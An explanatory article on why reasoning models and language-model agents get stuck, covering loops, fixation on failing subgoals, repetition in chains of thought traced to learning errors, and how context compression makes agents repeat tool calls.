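# Why reasoning models get stuck: fixation on a subgoal and the reliability of language-model agents

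## What it means for an agent to be stuck

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. Agents repair software, search the web, run laboratory simulations and play video games, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. An agent is stuck when it spends steps without getting closer to finishing the task or learning anything useful. It may rerun a search that has just failed, or look in more and more places for a file that does not exist. Models that reason well still get stuck, often after they have written down the evidence that their approach won't work.

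### How an agent runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that stopped working when it moved to a new server. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, handles a request like this. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

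The model does not change between steps, so it can use information about its earlier attempts only if that information is in the prompt or a tool can retrieve it.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the cycle its familiar form of thought, action and observation. At each step the agent chooses from a set of possible actions based on its context, which is everything that has happened so far. ReAct expands that set to include writing any free text, which it calls a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. It only adds to the context on which the next choice depends. A thought can split a goal into parts, note progress or interpret a failure. It can also be wrong, and a wrong thought stays in the context alongside the real observations.

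Agents have been getting stuck since the method was introduced. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 50 failed question-answering runs by Google's PaLM-540B. They attributed 47% of the failures to reasoning errors, a category that includes runs in which the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop.

Unlike PaLM, a reasoning model can produce thoughts without being shown examples written by people, because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts, usually by rewarding chains that end in a correct answer. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes an agent's step as two samples. The model first samples a thought given its memory and the latest observation, then samples an action given the thought and the memory. Reasoning training affects the first sample,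 making thoughts longer and usually better, with more checking and more alternatives. But the model still gets facts about the environment only from observations, and an action that follows from a mistaken thought carries over the mistake.

The model's context window limits how long the prompt can grow. It is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call. Long before the window is full, the model recalls its contents less accurately as tokens are added, a problem that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls context rot. So most long-running agents use context compression, replacing older parts of the history with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the summary has to be written before anyone knows what later steps will need from it, and that each new summary builds on the previous one. Summaries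 can therefore omit a failed search or restate a guess as fact.

The software that does all this is the harness. It supplies the tools, memory, prompts and step limits, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that it also controls when validation runs and when execution may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Being stuck is therefore a property of the model and harness together, and the same model may get stuck in one harness but not in another. *Beyond the Model* (2026) measures such effects by varying harness components while keeping the models and tasks fixed.

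Most tasks take more than one action, so agents work through subgoals, which are intermediate aims that are supposed to help complete the task. To get the program running again, the agent may decide to find out why it stops, then find the old configuration file, then copy it across. Some harnesses have tools for recording subgoals. Codex has one for updating a plan, and Claude Code keeps a to-do list. A subgoal can rest on a false assumption. The agent looks for the configuration file on the assumption that it exists, and if it doesn't, searching won't help, however well the agent does it.

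### Loops, fixation and persistence

The simplest way for an agent to be stuck is to loop, repeating the same text or the same action with the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines the second kind of loop precisely. It represents each step as a pair made up of the tool call (ignoring formatting differences) and the observation it returned. A step is a looping action if the same pair has already occurred in the run. In the paper's example, an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-8B has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It has one tool that finds an unvisited server and another that marks a server as visited. The agent searches three times without marking anything, so it gets the same coordinates each time, and the second and third searches are looping actions.

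A repeated call that returns something new is not a loop under this definition. The definition does count an agent as looping if it checks a slow job twice and reads "still running" both times, even though waiting may be the right choice. Chen and colleagues report that OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck only after the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row. The measured rate of looping depends on which definition is used.

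Fixation means continuing to pursue a subgoal after the available evidence favours dropping it. It is harder to spot when the agent varies its actions, as it may. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes what an agent's tools do partway through a run. In one episode, Qwen 3.6 27B had been finding files with a search function until the change made the function return empty results. The model tried other file patterns, reasoned that the archive might have a numeric suffix, and kept calling the broken function for the rest of a seven-step stretch. Each call had a plausible reason, and because the search terms differed, a detector that looks for exact repeats could miss the whole episode. The best-known case of fixation is a Gemini model that spent hours of a Pokémon game looking for an item, the TEA, that the game does not contain.

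Useful persistence can look much like being stuck. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only with noise of about 10% of the true height per reading. The right approach is to repeat the same command many times and average the readings. The models, queried in March and April 2025, mostly took too few readings. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, got 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for two of them (a gap far smaller than the noise), wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. On a similar task, weaker models sometimes repeated actions mechanically, so, as Everitt and colleagues concede, counting repeats does not distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

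Giving up is the opposite error. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) blocks an agent's path to a solution while leaving other paths open. GPT-5.4 often stopped altogether once its current branch looked useless, while Gemini kept searching. GPT-5.4 dropped the task along with the subgoal, whereas a good agent keeps working on the task and changes subgoals fairly readily.

"Task fixation" has no agreed definition. *ScrambleToolBench* describes a stuck belief. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that keep searching when nothing useful is left to find. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) uses "task insensitivity" for agents that follow cues in the context even without a usable description of the task, so that their actions are coherent but don't serve the goal. These concepts overlap, but they are measured differently, and the rate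 of one is weak evidence of the rate of another.

### When persistence becomes fixation

Whether an agent should keep pursuing a subgoal depends on how likely it still is to succeed and on what else it could be doing. Both can be expressed as numbers, and the ones below are invented.

The agent starts out 80% sure that the old configuration file exists. The server is large and its searches are rough, so if the file exists, each search finds it 30% of the time. If it does not exist, all searches fail. A failed search is then evidence against the file, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how much. After one failure there are two possibilities left. Either the file exists and the search missed it, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or there is no file, which had a probability of 0.2. The first accounts for 0.56 out of 0.76,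 so the agent should now be about 74% sure. Each further failure multiplies the 0.56 by another 0.7 and leaves the 0.2 alone. After n failures:

P(file exists) = (0.8 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.2)

Five failures bring this down to about 40%, and ten to about 10%.

A low probability alone is not a reason to stop searching. Suppose finishing the task is worth 100 points, finding the file finishes it, and each step subtracts 1 point. The agent could instead rebuild the settings from the program's source code, with an 8% chance of finishing the task at each step. A step of rebuilding is then worth 100 × 0.08 − 1 = 7 points, and one more search is worth 100 × 0.3 × P − 1 points.

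| Failed searches so far | Probability that the file exists | Chance that the next search finds it | Value of one more search | Value of one step of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 40% | 12% | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 32% | 9.6% | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 25% | 7.4% | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.0% | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The first seven searches are justified. After the seventh fails, switching to the source code is worth more than searching again, so an agent that runs an eighth search is fixated. Even after ten failures, another search is still better than doing nothing, and if there were no source code to fall back on, the agent would be right to continue through a fourteenth. Whether ten failed searches in a log show fixation therefore depends on what else the agent could have done.

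These calculations hold only if each search is a fresh attempt. If the agent sends the identical query to an unchanged server, it gets the identical answer, so the probability that the file exists doesn't change and the step is certain to lose a point. Repeating the query in this way is a loop, and it is a mistake even when the file very probably exists.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) notes that comparing single steps ignores the option value of continuing, which is the value of what the agent may learn from a step that does not itself succeed. This simplification is safe in the example here, because a failed search can only make the next one less promising and the rebuilding route has a fixed, known chance of success. It would be unsafe for an agent deciding whether to read an error log, because reading the log rarely finishes a task but may show which route to take.

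The drawbacks of switching matter too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies an agent that can search for a missing piece of information or ask a busy human for it, and proves that an optimal policy is to search until a certain number of searches have failed, then ask. In one of its cases, an agent already waiting for the human should keep searching until five searches have failed. If the drawbacks of asking are small, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits.

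In real runs, the observer doesn't know probabilities like the 80% and the 30%. To address this, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, built a question-answering task in which they controlled when the search tool failed. In some versions the tool recovered after one, two or three useless results, so stopping at the first was also a mistake. Using copies of the conversation that were kept out of the run itself, they asked the agent whether the latest result was useful, and how likely it was to succeed if it continued or if it answered now. Where the agent's own estimates favoured answering, Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 decision points and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. Continuing at the other points counts as fixation under the test above, using the agent's own estimates.

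The agents may have kept searching because it seemed to have no downside, since the basic prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues stated both, the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did answer, but mostly on the last permitted action. The habit was not limited to small open models. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. It answered only one of these questions unprompted, but when made to answer at that point, it got 114 right. Of the seven agents, only Claude Sonnet 5 used the evidence to decide when to stop without being prompted to, and it did so only in part.

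### Where the process can fail

An agent can go wrong at several points in the cycle, starting with text generation. A language model continues the text it is given, and repetition in that text makes further repetition more likely.

An agent can also get stuck because of how it uses its history. Compression may have removed the record of a failed attempt, or the record may still be there but have the wrong effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that a failed call recorded in the transcript made every model more likely to write that call again.

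An agent can also be stuck in its beliefs about its situation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a run in which an agent setting up a molecular simulation mistook a directory for a file. The agent attributed the resulting problems to the heating rate and revised none of its six hypotheses despite three errors.

Exploration can fail even when the agent knows that its plan no longer works. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents more than four thousand functions to choose from and made some unavailable mid-task, though every task could still be solved. The agents struggled to form a backup plan and carry it out.

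The last step is deciding to act, whether by running a test, switching or stopping. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) studies agents on scientific diagnosis and reports that they usually came across the evidence that would have settled the question but often failed to act on it.

A log seldom shows why an agent is stuck. An agent that searches for a configuration file an eighth time may have lost the record of the first seven searches, may still consider itself likely to find the file, may have no other approach to try, or may have judged the search hopeless and run it anyway. Better memory would help only in the first case.

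## Why a chain of thought repeats itself

A reasoning model can loop before it takes any action by repeating the same sentences in its chain of thought. These loops are easier to explain than repeated tool calls because they can occur without tools or faulty memory. The model is working only from the question and the text it has already written.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often nine open reasoning models repeat themselves, then reproduced the repetition in small models they trained. They point to errors in learning as a key cause, meaning mismatches between the patterns in a model's training text and the probabilities the model learned from it.

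A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampling rule then picks one. Temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the rule always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigned to it.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues used problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. They took 20 samples per setting and let each run to 30,000 tokens (words or word pieces). They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They did not use a repetition penalty, a common setting that lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used.

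Several of the models were made by distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on text from a stronger "teacher" model. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by training existing open models on chains of thought from its large model R1. The OpenThinker3 models were trained with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The number before the "B" in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters.

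| Model | Looping at temperature 0 | If 10 repeats of a 10-gram are enough | If a 30-gram must appear 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% | 49% | 3% |

The loosest definition counts far more cases as looping, but nearly all the extra cases that Pipis and colleagues read were false alarms, such as an algebraic expression that the model had good reason to repeat. Within each family, larger models loop less under all three definitions.

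The smallest OpenThinker3 student looped 30% of the time and its teacher 4%, but the teacher is also about twenty times larger, so the comparison mixes the effects of distillation and size. Comparing R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with QwQ-32B separates these effects somewhat better, since the two models are the same size but looped at 37% and 4%. The 1.5B OpenThinker3 model also looped less than the 32B R1-Distill model. How a model learned to reason evidently can matter more than its size, though the table can't isolate which part of the training is responsible. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, is one candidate, since QwQ-32B's developers used it. But Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped at 43%, and a version trained further with some reinforcement learning looped at 45%.

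Models also tend to loop more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues took each model's five easiest and five hardest problems, judged by its accuracy at temperature 0.8, and report 51% looping on the hard problems against 13% on the easy ones. The Phi-4 models instead looped more on easy problems. They would often find the answer, present it, and then get stuck repeating lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text," which can happen only after a model has solved the problem. A smaller check on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, again found more looping in smaller models than in larger ones, and in students than in their teachers.

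The ordinary chat versions of Phi-4 and of Qwen's 1.5B mathematics model hardly looped, while the corresponding reasoning models looped heavily. Output length may explain some of the difference, since the chat version of the Qwen model could write only 3,000 tokens. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models also loop more because they learn from text full of restatements, checks and fresh starts.

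### Why the easy step wins

In one of the AIME problems, the letters A to L are put into six random pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B starts well by working out the number of possible pairings. Then it writes that the two letters of each word are in alphabetical order, writes this again, and, after briefly moving on, repeats it until the run stops. The statement is true, but the solution depends on a different fact, which is that the last word can contain G only if no pair consists of two letters from H to L.

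The model gives a higher probability to a safe step that repeats earlier work than to a difficult step that would make progress. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. The term describes a pattern in the model's probabilities and doesn't imply that the model has any attitude to risk.

Their Proposition 3.1 shows how this can happen even when the teacher nearly always makes progress. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In situation i, the teacher takes the correct step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy step a₀, which is the same in every situation, with probability p. The student can't distinguish the situations, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them, q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for steps a₁ to aₙ.

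Training adjusts these probabilities to minimise the average cross-entropy loss, which penalises the student for assigning a low probability to what the teacher did:

loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

Given that the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss has one minimum, at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n, where the student matches the overall frequency of each step. The easy step keeps its full share, p, because it appears in every situation, while the remaining 1 − p is split among the n correct steps because each appears in only one situation.

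With p = 0.3, the teacher takes the easy step 30% of the time and makes progress the other 70%. The student splits that 70% evenly among n hard steps. If n is 1, the student matches the teacher exactly. If n is 2, each hard step gets 0.35, which is still more than the easy step's 0.3. If n is 3, each gets about 0.23, so greedy decoding switches to the easy step, even though the hard steps together still have a probability of 0.7.

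If the easy step is also cyclic (it repeats something already done), the student returns to much the same position. The same calculation then leads greedy decoding to the same choice.

In real text, a step is a chunk of several tokens. Pipis and colleagues argue that the result carries over, because training on each token also trains the probability of the whole chunk. But their argument has a gap, because greedy decoding compares single tokens and several hard steps may begin with the same one. Their probabilities would then add up at that first token, and greedy decoding might not choose the easy step. It isn't known how often this happens in real chains of thought.

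### A maze with one hard turn

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a star graph, where they could control everything. A start node leads to a root, and several separate paths run outwards from the root, each to its own end point. The prompt lists all the connections between randomly numbered nodes and specifies a start and a goal. The model has to write a walk from one to the other. In the training walks, each move goes one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

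Jumping back is easy to learn, because the model only has to copy the start node from the prompt. Most forward moves are also easy, because only one connection leads onwards. The root is harder, because the model must work out which path ends at the goal, and earlier research had shown that Transformers, the type of model used here, fail to learn this choice from next-token training. With five paths, a model that can't tell them apart should give each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, compared with 0.3 for jumping back. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, should then go back and forth between the start and the root.

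Pipis and colleagues trained a Transformer with 85 million parameters on two million such walks, and at low temperature it did bounce back and forth. It sometimes broke out after a while, because it can condition on the whole walk so far, but then it took an essentially arbitrary path. When the five paths were shorter, the same design learned the turn at the root almost perfectly and stopped looping. The number of paths and the 30% chance of jumping back stayed the same. This is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because the two cases differed in whether the model could learn the hard step.

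A student can also fail because it is too small. The 12-layer model still never looped under greedy decoding on the short-path graph with a larger set of node numbers, used to make the task harder. A 2-layer model with 14 million parameters jumped from the root back to the start about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer model with 7 million parameters did so about 53 times.

The small models also departed from Proposition 3.1, which predicts a probability of 0.3 for jumping back however hard the other step is. The average probability over visits to the root was 0.29 for the 12-layer model, 0.47 for the 2-layer model and 0.75 for the 1-layer model. Long loops inflate these averages because they contribute more visits, but the small models' averages remain above 0.3 when every walk is weighted equally. Pipis and colleagues suspect that training favours the jump because it is common and simple,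 but they leave the explanation to later work. Splitting the probability of the hard steps is enough to cause loops, but small models also seem biased towards repeating themselves.

### The same mistake again

Models can loop even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the training walk picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2 at the root. The trained model came close, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. In the corrected version of the paper, from October 2026, the top-ranked path was the same on consecutive visits to the root about 80% of the time, and the second-ranked path about 60% of the time. If the errors on each visit were unrelated, either rank would match about 20% of the time.

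Greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked option, so a slight but lasting preference is enough to send the model down the same wrong path again. Learning errors are not the only cause. The training walks contained no reason to avoid a path that had just failed, so even a model that had learned from them perfectly would face a five-way tie at every visit. It would loop too if its software always broke ties in the same order.

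Pipis and colleagues trained a model on walks in which the probability of each path already visited was reduced by 0.1. Under greedy decoding, the model always reached the goal and never took the same path twice. So a Transformer can learn to use its record of failures when the training data makes that record useful.

A combined version, with ten paths, shows how a failed attempt can become more likely to recur. The teacher picks the correct path half the time and divides the other half equally among four wrong ones, giving each 0.125. At first the student can't tell the paths apart, so it gives each 0.1. Once it has followed one of those wrong paths and come back, it can recognise that path and gives it the teacher's probability of 0.125. The remaining 0.875 is split among the nine paths it still can't distinguish, so each gets about 0.097, less than the path that just failed. Pipis and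 colleagues suggest this may explain why the model visited its most-used path an average of 17 times per walk, when a perfect student would need one visit.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake about the sum of the digits, concluded that the last digit had to be 0, and noted the contradiction. It then repeated the argument five more times, each time making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction.

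### How repetition feeds itself

When a loop begins, the model's token probabilities look fairly normal. As the text repeats, the probability of the most likely token climbs towards 1, and the model becomes less likely to leave the loop. Researchers had also seen this in older language models.

A tiny amount of repetitive training text can produce the effect. In the maze with the hard turn, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only bounced between the start and the root. These walks were too rare to change the model's early moves noticeably. But once the model had bounced several times, its history looked like one of them, and the probability of bouncing again rose towards 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of bounces rose from 6 to 34. Internet text also contains some long repetitions, so a real model may learn the same behaviour during its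 initial training.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured attention in models while they looped, mainly a 14B R1-Distill model and Qwen3-8B. Attention is the mechanism a Transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Most of the weight went to the very beginning of the text and to roughly the last 128 tokens. Once those recent tokens are all repetitions, they dominate the next prediction. These measurements fit a self-reinforcing loop, but they don't by themselves prove that attention keeps it going.

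Duan and colleagues also found that meaning starts to repeat before wording does. They sorted each sentence into one of 200 groups according to the model's internal state as it wrote it. Before the text began to repeat word for word, the sentences were already cycling through the same few groups. Many began with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe", as if starting a new attempt, but repeated an earlier one. A 30-gram counter would detect such a loop only after the model had been stuck for some time.

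### What raising the temperature does

Developers usually deal with loops by adding randomness. At temperature T, the sampling rule raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures therefore exaggerate the lead of the most probable step. For a student at the root of the five-path maze, with 0.3 for jumping back and 0.14 for each path, this gives:

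| Temperature | Chance of jumping back | Chance of taking the correct path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 stops the endless bouncing, but the student still hasn't learned which path is correct. At temperature 1 it takes the correct path 14% of the time, compared with 70% for the teacher, and no temperature can close that gap. Even an infinite temperature would only make all six moves equally likely, at about 17% each.

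The student therefore gets out of the loop but then wanders. Pipis and colleagues measured this on training walks that included some wrong paths, so that the model could learn to recover from them. These walks took the correct path on half of their visits to the root, so they needed two visits on average, while a student stuck at 14% would need about seven. At temperature 1, the trained model's walks were still about 2.7 times as long as necessary. Temperature worked much better in the maze where the model had only small, persistent errors. The model's walks there averaged 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a reasonable fix for small learning errors and a stopgap for large ones.

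Random sampling is also less likely to break a loop once it is under way. If each token of a 30-token passage has a 90% chance of following the previous repetition, the whole passage recurs only about 4% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it recurs 97% of the time, even at temperature 1. This may help explain why Duan and colleagues still found loops of repeated digits at temperature 1 with a mild repetition penalty. Their test problems included long divisions and square roots to hundreds of decimal places, whose correct answers can contain long runs of similar digits.

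### From mazes to real models

The maze experiments show that these mechanisms can cause loops. It is less certain that they cause the loops in real reasoning models, since the direct evidence comes from one student model and its teacher on two AIME problems.

For the problem about pairs of letters, Pipis and colleagues cut off the student's text where its final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which ones contained an insight needed for the solution. GPT-5 identified 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, it identified 32 of the teacher's and 8 of the student's. On the problem about divisibility by 22, all 50 of the teacher's continuations at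 temperature 0.7 escaped the contradiction, compared with 19 of the student's.

So the student puts less probability on progress than its teacher does when both are given the same text. Risk aversion would explain this, but so would the student being a weaker model that never learned the insight. The more specific claim is that the student divides its probability among several steps it can't tell apart. Testing this would require a list of the possible next steps and the probability of each. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have one, because the same step can be worded in many ways and several causes of looping may act at once.

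The teacher also fell into the same loop in all five greedy attempts when it continued from a later point in the divisibility problem, after the student had been repeating itself for a while. The teacher may have learning errors of its own, or the muddled text may have disrupted its predictions. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on distillation, gives some support to the second explanation. It describes teacher models whose predictions become vague and uninformative when they continue a student's badly degraded text, including one text that was stuck in a loop.

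Duan and colleagues disagree with Pipis and colleagues about whether looping depends on model size. On LoopBench, their set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, they found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. The two groups may disagree partly because they counted different things. Duan and colleagues separate loops of repeated statements from loops of repeated digits. In the Qwen3 family, from 8B to 32B, statement loops fall from 10% to 4% of responses, while digit loops rise from 19% to 26%. The statement loops, which are far more common in reasoning models than in others, look more like the ones in the AIME traces. Duan and colleagues also used different settings, with a repetition penalty and mostly a temperature of 0.6 for the open models. On the 2025 AIME problems, none of their open models looped in more than 10% of responses.

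Large models can get stuck in loops too. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) studied four models on long outputs and identified two, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, as especially prone to looping. Not all small models loop heavily. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B often wrote long, repetitive chains on tasks where it also scored badly, while another small model with the same 32,000-token training length kept its chains short on the easier tasks.

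If learning errors cause loops, changes to training should prevent them. Pipis and colleagues propose adding short hints to a teacher's text where a student finds it hard, but they haven't tested this. Liquid AI, a company that builds small models, had already noted in *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* that training on more examples of reasoning doesn't cure looping. It has since tried a narrower method, described in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), which finds the exact token at which a loop begins and trains the model to prefer other tokens that it already rated as plausible there. Liquid AI reports that looping in an early version of a 2.6B model fell from 10.2% to 1.4% and that test scores improved. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. *Jais 3* (2026) describes the same kind of training for six models, the largest with 375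 billion parameters.

Liquid AI's result fits the idea that a looping model often has a usable alternative but ranks it slightly too low. The result is weaker evidence about the hard steps, because the training rewards the model for choosing something other than the loop, whether or not that choice leads to the solution.

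## Why agents repeat actions they have already tried

When a chain of thought loops, the model's own earlier text keeps the loop going. An agent also gets observations from its environment, so it usually has evidence that its last attempt didn't help. That evidence can affect the next choice only if it is still in the context and the model gives it enough weight. Researchers can test these two conditions separately by deleting parts of an agent's history and recording what the model does next.

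### Counting repeated actions

Chen and colleagues, whose DeLoop paper appeared in October 2026, express their rule for looping actions (the same call with the same result as before) as a formula. Let aₜ be the tool call at step t and oₜ the observation it returned, and let κ be a function that removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. Then:

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, and 0 otherwise

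A step with sₜ = 1 is a looping action, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that contain at least one looping action. A thirty-step run with a single repeat counts, so a loop rate of 50% doesn't mean that the agent spends half its time repeating itself.

In the server-counting example, sₜ = 1 for the second and third searches. If the agent had marked the server as visited first, the search would have returned something else and sₜ would have been 0. The agent does mark the server later in the same run, so the model was capable of choosing the right action.

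The rule ignores near-duplicate calls, such as a search repeated with one argument changed. This is reasonable for studying compression, because when the harness summarised the history, exact repeats rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of the agent's actions, while near-duplicates fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. With the full history, runs that contained near-duplicates were more likely to succeed than runs without them, which suggests that many near-duplicates are ordinary exploration.

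### What happens when the history shrinks

Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves by calling tools. Whenever the history grew past a set length, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary. The same model wrote the summary and was told to keep exact values, results and the actions it had already taken.

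| What the agent's context contained | Runs with at least one looping action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Summary once the history passed 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Summary once it passed 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summary once it passed 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Older messages cut at 4,096 tokens, no summary | 65.3% |

Longer runs give agents more chances to repeat an action, so a higher loop rate could just reflect longer runs. To check this, Chen and colleagues measured the share of looping actions at each stage of a run. The difference was small in the first five steps, when agents looped in 4.1% of steps with 4,096-token summaries and 2.3% with the full history. By steps 16 to 20, the rates had risen to 42.8% with summaries and 13.9% with the full history.

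Compression had a similar effect on three Gemini models. It happens only in longer runs, which loop more anyway, so the fairer comparison is between runs with and without compression on tasks long enough to trigger it. On those tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 61.9% of runs with compression and 33.1% without, or 1.9 times as often. The paper's more prominent figure of 2.9 times compares those long tasks with the full set. On matched tasks, compression raised the looping rate from 46.5% to 65.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash and from 40.8% to 47.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

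Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. It looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries. This may be because it made little use of its history even when it had all of it.

All of these limits are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of tokens that current models can take in. The Gemini runs compressed at 1,400 tokens because their histories would otherwise have been too short to compress. The experiments are good evidence that compression causes loops, but they don't show how often a commercial agent will loop after its first summary.

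### Deleting a single record

A summary changes many things about the history, including its length, wording and order. To isolate the effect of losing one record, Chen and colleagues took 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to choose an action after compression. They prepared two versions of each history, one with the most recent completed tool call and its observation and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record present and in 48.8% with it removed. They chose the points before sampling any actions, so they weren't picking moments at which the model was prone to repeat.

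An agent often repeats an action because its context no longer includes the earlier attempt. The model then treats the call as new, and the call may still be the obvious next step.

A second experiment tested which kind of record helps. It used 150 points at which the agent had looped, and 80 at which trying again was reasonable because the same call had returned a different observation earlier in the run. The table gives the percentage of samples in which Qwen3-8B repeated the call.

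| What the context contained | Where the agent had looped | Where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| History from before the call was first made | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, with the note also giving the result | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History ending just after the call | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
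| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

A written intention to make a call had no effect on whether the model made it, but a record of the call and its result had a large effect. The record also helped the model tell pointless repeats from useful retries. With the full history, it repeated the call 16.5% of the time when a repeat was pointless and 51.7% of the time when a retry was useful.

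The record seems to become less effective at preventing repeats as more steps follow it, with the repeat rate rising from 4.9% just after the call to 16.5% later on. Part of that rise may be because the researchers picked moments when the agent had repeated itself.

The exact wording of the record hardly matters. On a separate set of 150 looping points, the model repeated the call in 43.3% of samples without any record, 15.3% with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and its result, and 16.5% with that statement placed inside the summary.

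These results appear to contradict *Feedback That Backfires*, which found that a failed call in the transcript made small models more likely to write the call again. But that paper tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on records of failed calls, while Chen and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on calls that mostly returned valid but unhelpful results. A record gives a model both text to copy and a reason not to copy it, and a very small model may respond only to the text. This is a guess, because nobody has run both tests on the same models.

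### Repeating an action that is on record

Qwen3-8B loops in 29.0% of runs even with its full history, so lost records are not the whole cause, and better records alone would not solve the problem.

Chen and colleagues reconstructed what the agent could see at each step of the compressed runs. In 25.2% of runs, the agent repeated a call that its context still contained verbatim. In another 32.1%, every call it repeated had already been summarized, which brings the overall rate to 57.3%. Since 25.2% is close to the repetition rate in full-history runs, the most natural reading is that the agent has a background tendency to repeat itself and compression adds more loops.

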